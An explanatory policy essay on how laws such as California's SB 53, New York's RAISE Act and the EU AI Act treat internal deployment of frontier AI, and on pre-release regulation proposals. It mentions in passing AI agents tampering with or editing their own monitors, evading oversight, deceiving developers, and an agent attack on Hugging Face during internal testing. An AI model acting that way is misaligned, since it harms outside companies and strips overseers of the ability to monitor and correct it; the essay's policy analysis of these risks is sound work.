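In return, withholding the model keeps it away from most criminals and rivals. If the model's main danger is hacking, this trade-off seems worthwhile for a few months, because limited access preserves the most urgent benefit better than it preserves the others.

Selected outsiders can also inspect how a company uses its models internally, while ordinary customers see only the released version with its safeguards. Mills (2026), in *California Sues OpenAI Over 81 Hidden AI Agent Incidents*, reports that OpenAI said four independent evaluators would monitor its systems during testing before release. Such evaluators could be much better placed than the public to notice an agent tampering with its monitor, provided that the company can't dismiss them for reporting it.

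### What do the rules require before internal use?

California's main law on advanced AI, *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53; California Legislature, 2025), treats release and internal use differently. It defines "deploy" as making a model available to a third party for use. By the time a large developer deploys a model, it must publish a report summarising its assessment of catastrophic risks and the role of outside evaluators. Sharing a model with business partners would normally count as deployment, but use by the developer's own staff does not, nor does access given mainly for evaluation.

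A large developer must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. The framework must also explain how the developer reviews those risks before it uses a model "extensively internally". Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses, the developer sends California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of the risks from internal use. An earlier version of the bill would have made such assessments public, but the Legislature amended it to keep them confidential.

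Three months between reports is a long time at the current pace of development. Anthropic's staff used Mythos for 42 days before its partners got access, so the whole internal stage could have fallen between two reports. The law doesn't require the state's approval for either stage. It also covers only models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, so it exempts models trained with less computing power, however capable they are.

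Developers must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, but loss of control counts as one only if it kills or injures somebody. An agent that escapes and hacks another company might therefore go unreported, unless it causes a catastrophe, such as more than $1 billion in damage, or deceives its developer in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. California's suit over the Hugging Face attack cites the state's laws on unfair competition and public nuisance.

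New York's RAISE Act takes effect at the start of 2027 and has the same requirements before public release, according to *Beware delaying public deployment*. Illinois has also passed a law on advanced AI (AEI, *Regulating the Frontier*, 2026). *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) lists SB 53, the RAISE Act and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI among the rules that require private periodic reports. It proposes that developers disclose each internal model's capabilities, uses and safety measures, and who is responsible for it. A useful report might include, for example, whether agents can edit the software that monitors them.

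*Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) calls it an open question whether the European Union's AI Act covers a model that never leaves the company, and *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) warns companies not to assume they are exempt. Even a law that clearly applied would be hard to enforce. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) points out that an internal system can keep changing without the distinct releases that usually prompt a new check, and that regulators see far fewer signs of trouble from outside.

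Companies also set rules for themselves. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* describes sandboxes for research, alignment tests and close monitoring for internal use, and protection against large-scale misuse for public release. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* says developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any advanced reinforcement learning run, with full safety cases as a long-term aim. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI paused this kind of training for two weeks on the latest models it meant to deploy. A company that enforces its own rules may fail to follow them, and California alleges that OpenAI had done so before the attack.

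### Proposals to regulate before release

CFG's *Why we should regulate AI before development* argues that governments should decide which systems are too dangerous to build and require evidence of safety before development begins. Even if a developer never meant to release a dangerous model, someone could steal it or the company could release it by accident. But regulators can't test a model that doesn't exist yet, so they would have to rely on predictions of its abilities.

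A check between training and internal use could draw on more evidence. In *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, Lorica (2026), who is generally wary of new AI rules, finds it more practical to require companies to evaluate a model before using it to build a successor. He asks who would set the criteria and decide whether the model passes. *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026) describes a milder proposal, from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, to make companies disclose how they use AI to develop new models.

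Other proposals act only at release. Neely (2026) reports in *Anthropic drafted an AI safety bill with court-enforced release blocks* that the bill would let the US Commerce Department ask a judge to block a release that poses an imminent risk of 50 or more deaths or $1 billion in damage. This could prevent a disaster, but unless the court could also restrict internal use, the company could keep building on the blocked model. *Beware delaying public deployment* argues that holding developers liable for harm would also miss internal use, because internal use causes no direct harm. The Hugging Face attack weakens that objection, because internal testing did harm an outside company and California is now seeking penalties.

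Slowing internal work is also harder than restricting one model. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI confined its Astra model to more secure research environments because of early evidence of dangerous hacking ability. In the following week, the computing power used for reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59%, according to OpenAI, but an increase for other models made up for about 85% of the fall. By those figures, the total dropped by about 2%. A slowdown that applied only to the most dangerous model would therefore let a company use nearly all of the same computers for the next one. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has called for a voluntary slowdown across the industry and for mandatory safety rules.
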